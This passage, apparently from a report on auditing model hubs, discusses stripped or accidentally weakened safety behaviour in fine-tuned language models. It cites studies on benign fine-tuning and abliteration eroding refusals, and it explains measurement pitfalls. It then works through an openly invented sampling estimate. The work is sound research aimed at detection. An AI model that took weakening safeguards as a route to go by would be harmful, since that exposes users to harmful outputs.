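A behavioural test also finds models that accidentally lost their tendency to refuse. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on several ordinary datasets. After training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, the model complied with between 34.4% and 59.0% of harmful requests, depending on the training run's random seed. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it complied with only 0.3%.

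The least compliant modified model in the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* answered 35% of harmful prompts, so an accidentally weakened model can comply more often than a deliberately stripped one. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers don't realise that their fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards. Lineage can help separate the two cases, because a training dataset of harmful answers suggests intent, while one of programming exercises doesn't.

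#### Choosing the measure

Fraser's team also found that seemingly trivial changes to fine-tuning produced surprisingly different safety results, so one test of a model near the cut-off may be unreliable. The result also depends on how safety is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models often comply with a request but give a safe answer. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, harmful answers became less common during training while compliance rose overall. A researcher would therefore conclude that the model had become less safe by counting refusals, but safer by judging its answers.

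The test also has to format prompts the same way for both models. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* discarded one run because the abliterated model's repository had a different chat template from the original's. The paper repeated the run with the original template so that the results would reflect the change in weights and not the prompt format.

### What a random sample could show

A random sample would give the missing estimate of how many stripped models carry no label. All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose a hub has 100,000 unlabelled derivatives. Researchers test a random 500 against their originals, check the lineage of the suspicious ones, and find that 5 are stripped. The estimate for all 100,000 is:

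100,000 × 5 / 500 = 1,000

This estimate depends on only five models, so its margin is wide. The exact 95% interval for the stripped share runs from about 0.33% to 2.32%, or about 325 to 2,320 stripped models. If the researchers tested 2,000 derivatives and found 20 stripped, the estimate would still be 1,000, but the interval would narrow to between about 610 and 1,540.

The result would also give an estimate of recall. If a label search had already found 4,000 stripped models on the same hub, the total would be about 5,000 and recall about 80%. With the sample of 500, recall could be from 63% to 92%.

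False alarms could ruin the estimate, because a test that wrongly flagged 1% of intact models would flag about five in a sample of 500 even if none were stripped. The researchers would have to check every positive result by repeating the prompts, comparing the model's weights with the original's and looking for signs of intent. With only a handful of positives, this would add little work compared with the first round of tests.

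The estimate applies only to the list the researchers sample from. If they list derivatives by declared base model, the list will leave out MythoMax and every other model whose base-model field is empty. They could instead sample from all unlabelled models that generate text, but they would then have to work out for themselves which base model many of these came from.
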